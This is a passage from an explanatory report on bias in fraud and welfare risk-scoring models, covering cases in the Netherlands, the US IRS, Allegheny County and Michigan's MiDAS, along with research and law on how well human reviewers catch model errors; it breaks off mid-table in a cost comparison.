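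Proxies can cause the same problem without any machine learning, as the Dutch student-grant agency DUO found. Students who lived away from their parents could get a grant, and some falsely claimed to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a points system to help decide whom to investigate. It gave more points to students who were younger, in vocational education, or registered close to their parents' address. The distance rule makes sense because it is easier to fake a move nearby than one across the country. None of the rules used migration background.

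*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined the system using data on more than 250,000 students. The researchers tested a method for finding bias when an auditor doesn't know anyone's ethnic background. The method repeatedly splits students into clusters with similar characteristics to find those that the system rates as high risk unusually often. The researchers then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background. For 2014 they found three clusters.

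| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If students in the same cluster were equally likely to be rated high risk whatever their background, these figures would mean that DUO's system rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others. This estimate is rough because the researchers had no data on individual students' backgrounds.

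The audit measured who came under suspicion but not whether the suspicion was correct. DUO knew the outcome only for the 3,179 students it had checked by hand. European law can allow a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The Dutch government did not defend DUO's rule, and in 2024 it apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

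Deleting a sensitive input also makes bias harder to find. DUO couldn't compare students by background until the national statistics office supplied the figures, and the disparity had gone unnoticed for over ten years.

### Equal error rates or equal precision

Even an agency with all the data must decide what equal treatment means. It could aim for equal false positive rates, so that an honest person has the same chance of a wrong flag in every group, or for equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. When recorded fraud rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't do both.

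Two hypothetical towns, Easton and Weston, have 1,000 claimants each. The fraud rate is 10% in Easton and 20% in Weston, and in both towns the model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants. In Easton it flags 80 fraudulent claims and 90 honest ones, so its precision is 47%. In Weston it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 80 honest ones, so its precision is 67%. A flagged claimant is therefore more likely to be innocent in Easton than in Weston. To bring Weston's precision down to 47% while catching the same frauds, the agency would have to flag 180 honest people there instead of 80, raising the false positive rate from 10% to 22.5%.

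The conflict arises whether or not the recorded difference is real. If Weston's rate is higher only because investigators wrongly recorded more fraud there, both measures will reflect that error, and an agency could equalise either one without treating the towns fairly.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to avoid these problems. In 2019 it began work on Smart Check, a model that would decide which welfare applications to investigate, as caseworkers normally did. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also consulted welfare recipients, whose council advised it to stop the project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using interviews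 with the people who built and opposed it.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the most detailed figures. The journalists wrote tests, which city staff ran on the confidential data. The results below are for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
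| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants when judged by its false positive rate, but against Dutch applicants when judged by its precision, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the measure in the last row, under which a fair model spreads unnecessary investigations evenly across groups. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

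The city then reweighted the training data, so some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases. Counting each of those 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter gives both groups a total weight of 50. If the city also balances the Western cases this way, the weighted data no longer shows a link between nationality and problems. Reweighting removes the link whether or not it was false, so it could also erase a real difference and leave an error in the opposite direction.

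After the reweighting, the share of wrongly flagged applicants was almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in precision grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in a public register of algorithms, that Smart Check selected applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

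Neither claim proved true when the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people than the city wanted, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' flags. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In November the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

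The excess flags probably arose because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the actual population. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was therefore too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The real shares may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

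The comparison with caseworkers is also indirect. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which prevented a comparison on the same applications. The pilot is good evidence that the model failed to deliver the promised improvement, but it doesn't show much about whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer that summer.

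### What the American tax agency was looking for

A model that predicts the wrong thing can produce a racial gap even when its labels come from careful, random checks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. They estimate that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods, and the range reflects that method's uncertainty.

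Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS selects these claimants for audit largely by computer, without using race. To find out what caused the gap, the researchers had to estimate who had underpaid, including people the IRS would not normally have checked. They used nearly 72,000 audits from the random samples of taxpayers that the IRS audits each year, which avoid the selective labels problem. They then simulated other ways to choose the same number of claimants for audit.

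| Basis for selecting credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS was looking mainly for people who had claimed too much in credits. If it had looked for the most unpaid tax from any source, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. Most of the largest underpayments came from people who hid business income and so appeared poor enough for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. The researchers suggest that family structure contributes to this, since an unmarried partner generally can't claim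 the other partner's child.

Prediction errors added to the gap. Selecting by predicted overclaiming led to more audits of Black claimants than selecting by true overclaiming. One possible reason is that the birth records available to the IRS more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The IRS's selection formula is confidential, so the simulations use a substitute, which produced nearly the same gap as the actual audits.

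Cost gave the IRS a practical reason for its choice. Checking a credit claim by post cost about $23, while auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370. The researchers calculate that the extra tax found by the more expensive audits would far exceed their extra cost. The postal audits were also a flawed source of labels. If a taxpayer didn't answer the letter, the IRS usually refused the credit, although many people who don't reply may be entitled to it. Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A model trained on these results would treat an unanswered letter as evidence of a false claim.

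In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised substantially fewer postal audits of these credits, changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and planned trials of two other selection methods. A committee letter published by the US Treasury (2024) adds that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of cases from each stream of returns and now picked the most productive ones as the season went on. Neither document reports how far the racial gap has narrowed.

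### What Dutch reviewers were told about flagged families

The risk classification model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used citizenship as a direct input, not through a proxy. The tax authority used the model from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit, and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the system from official documents, including an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

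When the model flagged a family, an official had to review the case by hand but received no information about what had raised the score. If the score was high because of the applicant's nationality, the official didn't know that and so couldn't discount it. Parents who asked what they had done wrong couldn't get an answer either.

The rules made harmless mistakes look like fraud. A missing signature or a late contribution to childcare fees could lead the authority to demand a large sum at once. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to treat doubtful cases as fraud. A reviewer who searched a flagged file for a defect would often have found one, but many files that nobody opened might have had the same defect.

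The model adjusted itself based on experience. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the result as a discriminatory loop, in which the model flagged non-Dutch applicants as potential fraudsters more often than Dutch ones. As in the earlier calculation, such a difference can persist if findings from flagged files become new labels. Checking whether the gap also widened would require the model's scores from successive years.

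Officials also discriminated without the model. When they suspected some people of a certain nationality of fraud, they manually searched for every applicant with that nationality, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The model was only one cause, and removing it would not have fixed the harsh laws, the pressure to recover money or officials' failure to heed warnings.

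### What is known about bank payments

Far less is known about bias in payment fraud models, because banks rarely publish outcomes for different groups of customers. Bias also enters these models differently, because most of a bank's fraud labels come from customers' complaints and so depend less on whom investigators chose to check.

Blocked payments can still create a feedback loop if the bank records them as fraud. Suppose customers make 100,000 payments to Thailand and 100,000 to Spain, and 100 in each set are fraudulent. The bank blocks 1,000 of the payments to Thailand and 200 of those to Spain at random. Its records will contain about 1,099 frauds for Thailand and 300 for Spain, counting the blocked payments and the frauds that customers report later. The next model trained on these records will learn that payments to Thailand are almost four times as risky. It will then block more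 payments by people with family in Thailand, who may share a nationality or ethnic background.

Researchers often study bias in banking using the Bank Account Fraud dataset, which a team at Feedzai released in 2022. It contains artificial applications to open a bank account, generated to resemble a real bank's data, including the applicant's age, income and employment status. Several versions contain deliberate distortions, such as a higher fraud rate in one age group, so researchers can test whether a method of correcting bias works under known conditions. They can't use the dataset to measure how biased real banks are, because the Feedzai team chose the size of the distortions. Opening an account is also a different decision from approving Ana's payment.

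### Whether human review removes the bias

The investigators in the first example never made a mistake, but the records they produced were still biased. A perfect reviewer would clear all 980 honest foreign-born claimants who were investigated. That would protect them from a false accusation but not from being investigated, and only 196 honest native-born claimants were investigated. She would also miss the 196 undetected frauds among native-born claimants, because those cases would never reach her.

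Reviewers have their own biases, which can reduce or add to the model's. Suppose a model wrongly flags 200 of 1,000 honest non-Dutch applicants and 100 of 1,000 honest Dutch ones. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of the non-Dutch flags and 60% of the Dutch ones, 80 non-Dutch and 60 Dutch applicants face an unnecessary investigation, and the gap falls from 100 people to 20. If she instead confirms 60% of the non-Dutch flags and 40% of the Dutch ones, the numbers are 120 and 40. The review still spares 140 people an investigation, but honest non-Dutch applicants are now three times as likely as honest Dutch ones to be investigated, up from twice as likely without the review.

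The best evidence on which is more realistic comes from Amsterdam, because the city measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions as well as its model's. Before the reweighting, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. So the model did not simply copy the caseworkers' bias, even though it had learned from their past investigations.

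Lighthouse Reports notes that caseworkers may have mislabelled more non-Dutch applicants in the training data. How caseworkers chose whom to investigate could also explain the difference. If they were cautious about investigating non-Dutch applicants and did so only when the evidence was strong, those investigations would have found problems more often, and a model trained on them would have learned to rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier. The strong tips in the first example had the same effect.

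Other evidence is less favourable to human reviewers. Dutch childcare officials searched by nationality on their own initiative. In the American bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the judges whose overrides made decisions worse reported giving more weight to demographic facts such as race. These cases make it hard to assume that a reviewer will remove bias, though they don't show that reviewers usually add it.

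Supporters of models argue that a model's bias is at least easier to measure and correct. Testers can change one input, rerun the model on the same applications, and see exactly how the scores change. Elzayn and colleagues could estimate what would happen if the IRS pursued a different target, without any new audits. A caseworker can't judge the same application again as if she had never seen it, and her colleague may judge it differently. Amsterdam found its model's bias before the model affected any applicants, but its caseworkers had been screening people for years before anyone measured theirs.

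Measuring a model's bias requires knowing or estimating which group each person belongs to. Many organisations don't have this data, and privacy law often restricts collecting or estimating it. In *Prepared Remarks* (Werfel, 2023), the IRS commissioner said the agency would use estimates of race to study past audits, but never to choose whom to audit.

Amsterdam's pilot showed that correcting the bias is harder than measuring it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the model by nationality could leave it unfair to a smaller group, such as migrant women. Checking every such group soon becomes impossible because the groups get too small. Two sexes, two nationality groups, parents and non-parents, and five age bands make 40 combinations, so a pilot with 1,600 applicants would have an average of 40 people in each. If the model wrongly flagged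 five people in one group and eight in another, nobody could tell whether the difference came from bias or chance.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes that technical corrections can't solve the problem and that a human reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard. Amnesty argues that data about people always reflect past inequality, and that a biased goal would produce discrimination even with perfect data. It therefore wants governments to ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, and to allow it elsewhere with safeguards such as transparency and a right to redress. The tax study supports the point about goals, since the IRS's choice of target accounted for much of the gap. But it also suggests that a different target could reverse the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the view that technical changes achieve nothing.

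Banning a model also leaves open who will choose the cases instead. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, since the old process had its own biases. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but, as of mid-2025, had postponed it several times.

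## Whether human reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, but many organisations keep the model and have a person check its flags. This protects Ana only if the analyst notices that a flag is wrong and corrects it. An analyst can fail at either step, even when the decisive fact is on her screen or she could get it with a phone call.

### Why reviewers accept wrong scores

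Green explains that automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. An analyst makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as by refusing Ana's payment after the clinic has confirmed it. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Fraud analysts mostly see payments the system has already flagged, so commission errors are the main danger to honest customers.

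Experimental results vary on how strong automation bias is, partly because the experiments test different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no automation bias, experts did tasks that matched their work.

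*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy task, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. A wrong fraud score is harder to notice than a wrong identification, because a score of 25% can be correct even if Ana's payment turns out to be genuine.

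Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. In one of his examples, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Even a careful reviewer can give the score too much weight. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse what happens when people treat a recommendation as independent evidence although it rests on facts they have already considered. Suppose 15% of the payments in the review band are fraudulent. The hour, amount and country of Ana's payment raise the model's estimate to 25%, which multiplies the odds of fraud by about 1.9. An analyst who weighs the same facts also reaches 25%. The score gives her no new information, but if she counts it as further evidence,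 she multiplies the odds by 1.9 again and reaches 39%.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the damage from counting shared information twice depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. Even people who double-count do better with the AI's advice if the overlap is small. When there is a lot of overlap, a person with advice always does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. In that case, the person should decide without advice until the AI is good enough to decide by itself.

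Reviewers also catch fewer mistakes when rejecting the model's answer takes more effort than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to reject them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bank creates the same imbalance if an analyst must justify releasing a flagged payment in writing but can refuse it with one click.

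Targets that reward speed make it harder for analysts to check alerts carefully. An analyst who has to clear 12 alerts an hour has five minutes for each. If she spends 15 minutes reaching the clinic in Bangkok, she falls two alerts behind. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite earlier research suggesting that people rely more on the machine when they are under time pressure or their tasks are complex.

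Long runs of false alarms can have the opposite effect, because analysts learn to distrust the system. At a precision of 14%, an analyst's next ten alerts have a 22% chance of all being false. After many such runs, she may start releasing payments by habit, including the occasional fraudulent one.

Blame pushes her back towards refusing. Suppose an analyst expects blame *B* if she releases a fraud and blame *C* if she refuses a genuine payment. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should refuse whenever the probability of fraud is above

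*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If managers investigate every fraud that an analyst released but rarely hear from customers she refused, *B* might be 20 times *C*. She would then refuse any payment with a fraud probability above about 5%. Under the online merchant's assumed costs of 3 and 0.8 times the payment's value, the limit would be 21%. The analyst would therefore refuse many payments that her employer would rather release, and she might do so without trusting the model.

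Accountability can also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. To get this benefit, a bank has to hold analysts accountable for wrong refusals as well as missed frauds, so it needs to find out about both.

### Child-protection workers who overrode faulty scores

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of a model's mistakes. When someone phones the county's hotline about a child, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. From August 2016 workers also saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. It estimated the risk that the county would later place the child outside the home, or that someone would call about the child again. If the placement score was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

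The county later discovered a technical fault that had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced. They studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, leaving out those in which the worker had no choice.

The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those the fault had underestimated and to about 30% of the others. Cases that should have been in the mandatory range had roughly the same chance of an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even one more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support these decisions. In the same range of displayed scores, more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to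 services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

Call workers had heard the allegation and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that the information and the experience both helped, but they couldn't test them separately. They wonder whether workers who start after such a tool launches will be as good at spotting its errors.

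The workers in this study, which is often cited in favour of human review, were better at catching missed risks than false alarms. That is less encouraging for an honest bank customer, who suffers when a score is too high. The workers showed no clear tendency to discount overestimated scores, except at the top of the scale. There, they investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because the score was only one reason to investigate and even the corrected score was an estimate.

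A more recent trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), tested whether such a score improves decisions. At an American child-protection agency, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care. In the trial's sample of 4,681, children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

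The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm, but not more of the children with high scores, so they weren't simply following the score. Their meeting notes suggest that seeing the score led them to consider information it didn't include, such as recent changes in the family. The improvement was concentrated in complex cases, including those where the workers had said they were unsure.

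This is good evidence that a score can help people. It is less certain that people also improve on the score, because the agency couldn't legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that the teams with the score probably outperformed it.

### Compared with the better of the two alone

Laboratory experiments can include the condition that the child-protection agency couldn't. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how people, AI systems and the two together performed on the same task. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary.

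People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks that, like fraud review, require a choice between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The average combines very different results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

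| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Research suggests that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews also can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. This is a problem for human review of fraud scores, since organisations usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff. They then ask those staff to check the model, which Green calls a mismatch.

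Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people working with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some errors by the agents may have gone unnoticed, but the result closely matches the earlier one and rests on almost entirely different experiments.

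Both analyses mix very different tasks, and neither average predicts what will happen at a particular bank. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had the person and the AI each make the complete decision. Only three gave them separate parts of the task, and the gain in those three could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways too. In fraud detection, an analyst and a model divide the work when the analyst phones the clinic while the model scores the payment.

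Real workplaces may also differ from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight uses controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. One of the largest real-world examples in fraud detection is more than ten years old.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

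Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) identified suspected fraud in unemployment claims and assessed penalties. It decided many cases without human involvement and sent others to an investigator. The state later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from that period. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the final figures.

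| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate of 93%, as in a University of Michigan explainer (2024) and a letter from the agency's director (Dale, 2023). According to the Associated Press (2017), this figure comes from an earlier state review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers nearly twice as many computer-only findings.

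In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could find a mismatch between wages and benefits, but that alone doesn't show that anyone lied.

The figures can't show whether investigators reduced the error rate, even though the rate was roughly half as high in the cases they handled. The state didn't assign cases to investigators at random, and it reviewed only findings of fraud, so cases in which an investigator cleared the claimant aren't in the table. Suppose 100 cases reached investigators and 85 were false, the same share as among the computer's own findings. To end up with 44% false findings while confirming all 15 real frauds, the investigators would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people. But if only 44 of the 100 cases were false from the start, investigators who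 confirmed every case without reading it would have produced the same 44%.

The state later judged that about 9,900 of the fraud findings involving an investigator were wrong, so human involvement did not prevent thousands of false accusations. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains many of these errors. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

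Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other nine weeks. Averaging her wages over the quarter gives $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in all nine weeks she claimed benefits. An investigator who checked the calculation would have found it correct, and could have prevented the accusation only by rejecting the agency's averaging method, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

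If the agency had upheld all the findings based on averaging, its reversal rate for this group would have been 13% instead of 47.5%. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't do, so some of the reversed findings may have been right. Most of the errors therefore seem to have come from a bad rule that both the staff and the software used, rather than from staff trusting the software too much.

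Missing information explains most of the rest. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the original decision. Administrative law judges also reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the appeals they heard in the year to September 2016, often after hearing facts that the agency hadn't had.

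In August 2015, Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone, and it now requires staff to review every accusation. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer reported daily calls from people with problems similar to the old ones. One lawyer's calls can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason to check how often decisions are reversed under the new system before assuming that staff review worked.

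### What the law counts as human involvement

Many laws would treat the two rows of Michigan's table differently, because they restrict only decisions made without a person. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which national law may authorise such decisions.

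Of the 41 policies that Green reviewed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions in this way. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". If the restriction on solely automated decisions is read literally, an agency could avoid it by having someone click "confirm". European guidance on Article 22 tries to prevent this by requiring that the review be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

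In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score and a separate company had refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same argument could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, since a bank may refuse nearly every payment above a certain score. But the case concerned credit, and anyone making this argument would still have to show that a declined payment affects the customer as seriously as a refused loan.

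Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions, which it defines as those with no meaningful human involvement. Organisations may generally make such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The definition matters for cases like HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, which staff carried out without the payroll records in front of them.

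Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the design of the system as well as the decision. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

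These duties usually don't apply to a bank's fraud model, because the Act classifies systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. It makes no such exemption for systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. An EU agency that used a system like MiDAS would therefore have to comply with Article 14, while Ana's bank would not, though the GDPR applies to both. It is less clear whether Article 14 would cover a benefits model that only selects claims for investigation.

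The duties for high-risk benefit systems will apply from December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard all these regimes rely on. The evidence supports some of their requirements better than others. Reviewers clearly need authority to overrule the system, but the cases of American judges and Michigan's investigators show that authority isn't enough. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection, because research found that the bias persisted after training. Green also doubts that reviewers benefit from understanding how the system works, because in several studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI that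 provided explanations, but this is compatible with Green's point, since explanations could improve decisions on average and still make errors harder to spot.

Some guidance suggests a simpler test, under which decisions count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The right amount of agreement depends on the system's precision. A perfect analyst will reject 86 of every 100 flags if 14% are correct, but only ten if 90% are correct. In the second case, an analyst who rejected ten flags at random would have the same agreement rate, but on average she would let through nine frauds and help one honest customer. A regulator would need to know which flags the analyst rejected and whether she was right.

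### When review works

Reviewers need enough time to look something up, though that may not take long. The child-protection teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills decided each case within minutes, but one member searched the records while another took notes. A fraud analyst working alone could do something similar if her target allowed time for a phone call. The bank could also set no target for payments above a certain value, so that analysts don't have to choose between looking into Ana's clinic and clearing three other alerts.

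Reviewers need authority over the rules as well as the individual case. Workers in Allegheny County overrode scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so a moderate obstacle doesn't always stop people who have good evidence. But the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that an obstacle to only one of the choices will skew decisions, so a bank should ask for the same justification whether the analyst releases a payment or refuses it. Michigan's investigators would also have needed a way to report that averaging wages produced false accusations, and a manager who would act on the report.

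The reviewer also needs information that the model didn't use. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. In Allegheny County, the call itself and the correct records provided this information. The officials who reviewed flagged families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal didn't even know what had raised the score. A bank can make an analyst's view more independent by hiding the score until she has recorded a preliminary decision. Green cites experiments in which this improved results, though he doubts that design changes can fully solve the problem.

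Without feedback on outcomes, neither the analyst nor her manager can tell whether the review works. Feedback also has to continue, because people's behaviour changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

A bank usually doesn't learn whether a payment it refused was genuine, so it has to create some feedback. It could mix old payments known to be genuine or fraudulent into an analyst's queue. If she refused 20 of 50 genuine ones, her true rate of wrong refusals would probably be between 26% and 55%, which is imprecise but enough to show a serious problem. Old payments test only how she uses the information on her screen, since she can't usefully phone a clinic about a bill that someone paid last year. To find out whether her calls help, the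 bank would have to follow up real refusals and ask clinics like the one in Bangkok whether they had been expecting the money.

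## Choosing which cases go to a person

A phone call to the clinic could resolve Ana's case, but a bank can't call about every payment. It has to choose which payments to approve, which to block and which to send to a person for review. The right choice depends on the fraud score, the harm each kind of mistake would do and the quality of the review.

### The expected cost of each choice

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if a fraud goes through, and *C* the harm if the bank blocks a genuine payment. A review costs *r* in staff time. The reviewer misses a share *m* of frauds and wrongly blocks a share *f* of genuine payments. Over many similar payments, the average cost of each choice is:

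- approve: *pL*
- block: (1 − *p*)*C*
- review: *r* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fC*

In Ana's case *L* is €4,800, and we suppose *C* is €1,500. An analyst who only reads the screen costs €10, misses half of the frauds and blocks 12% of genuine payments. These error rates are about the same as those of the online merchant's analysts when they saw the score. Suppose a reviewer who also phones the customer costs €40, misses 10% of frauds and blocks 2% of genuine payments.

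| Choice | Fraud probability 1% | Fraud probability 25% | Fraud probability 90% |
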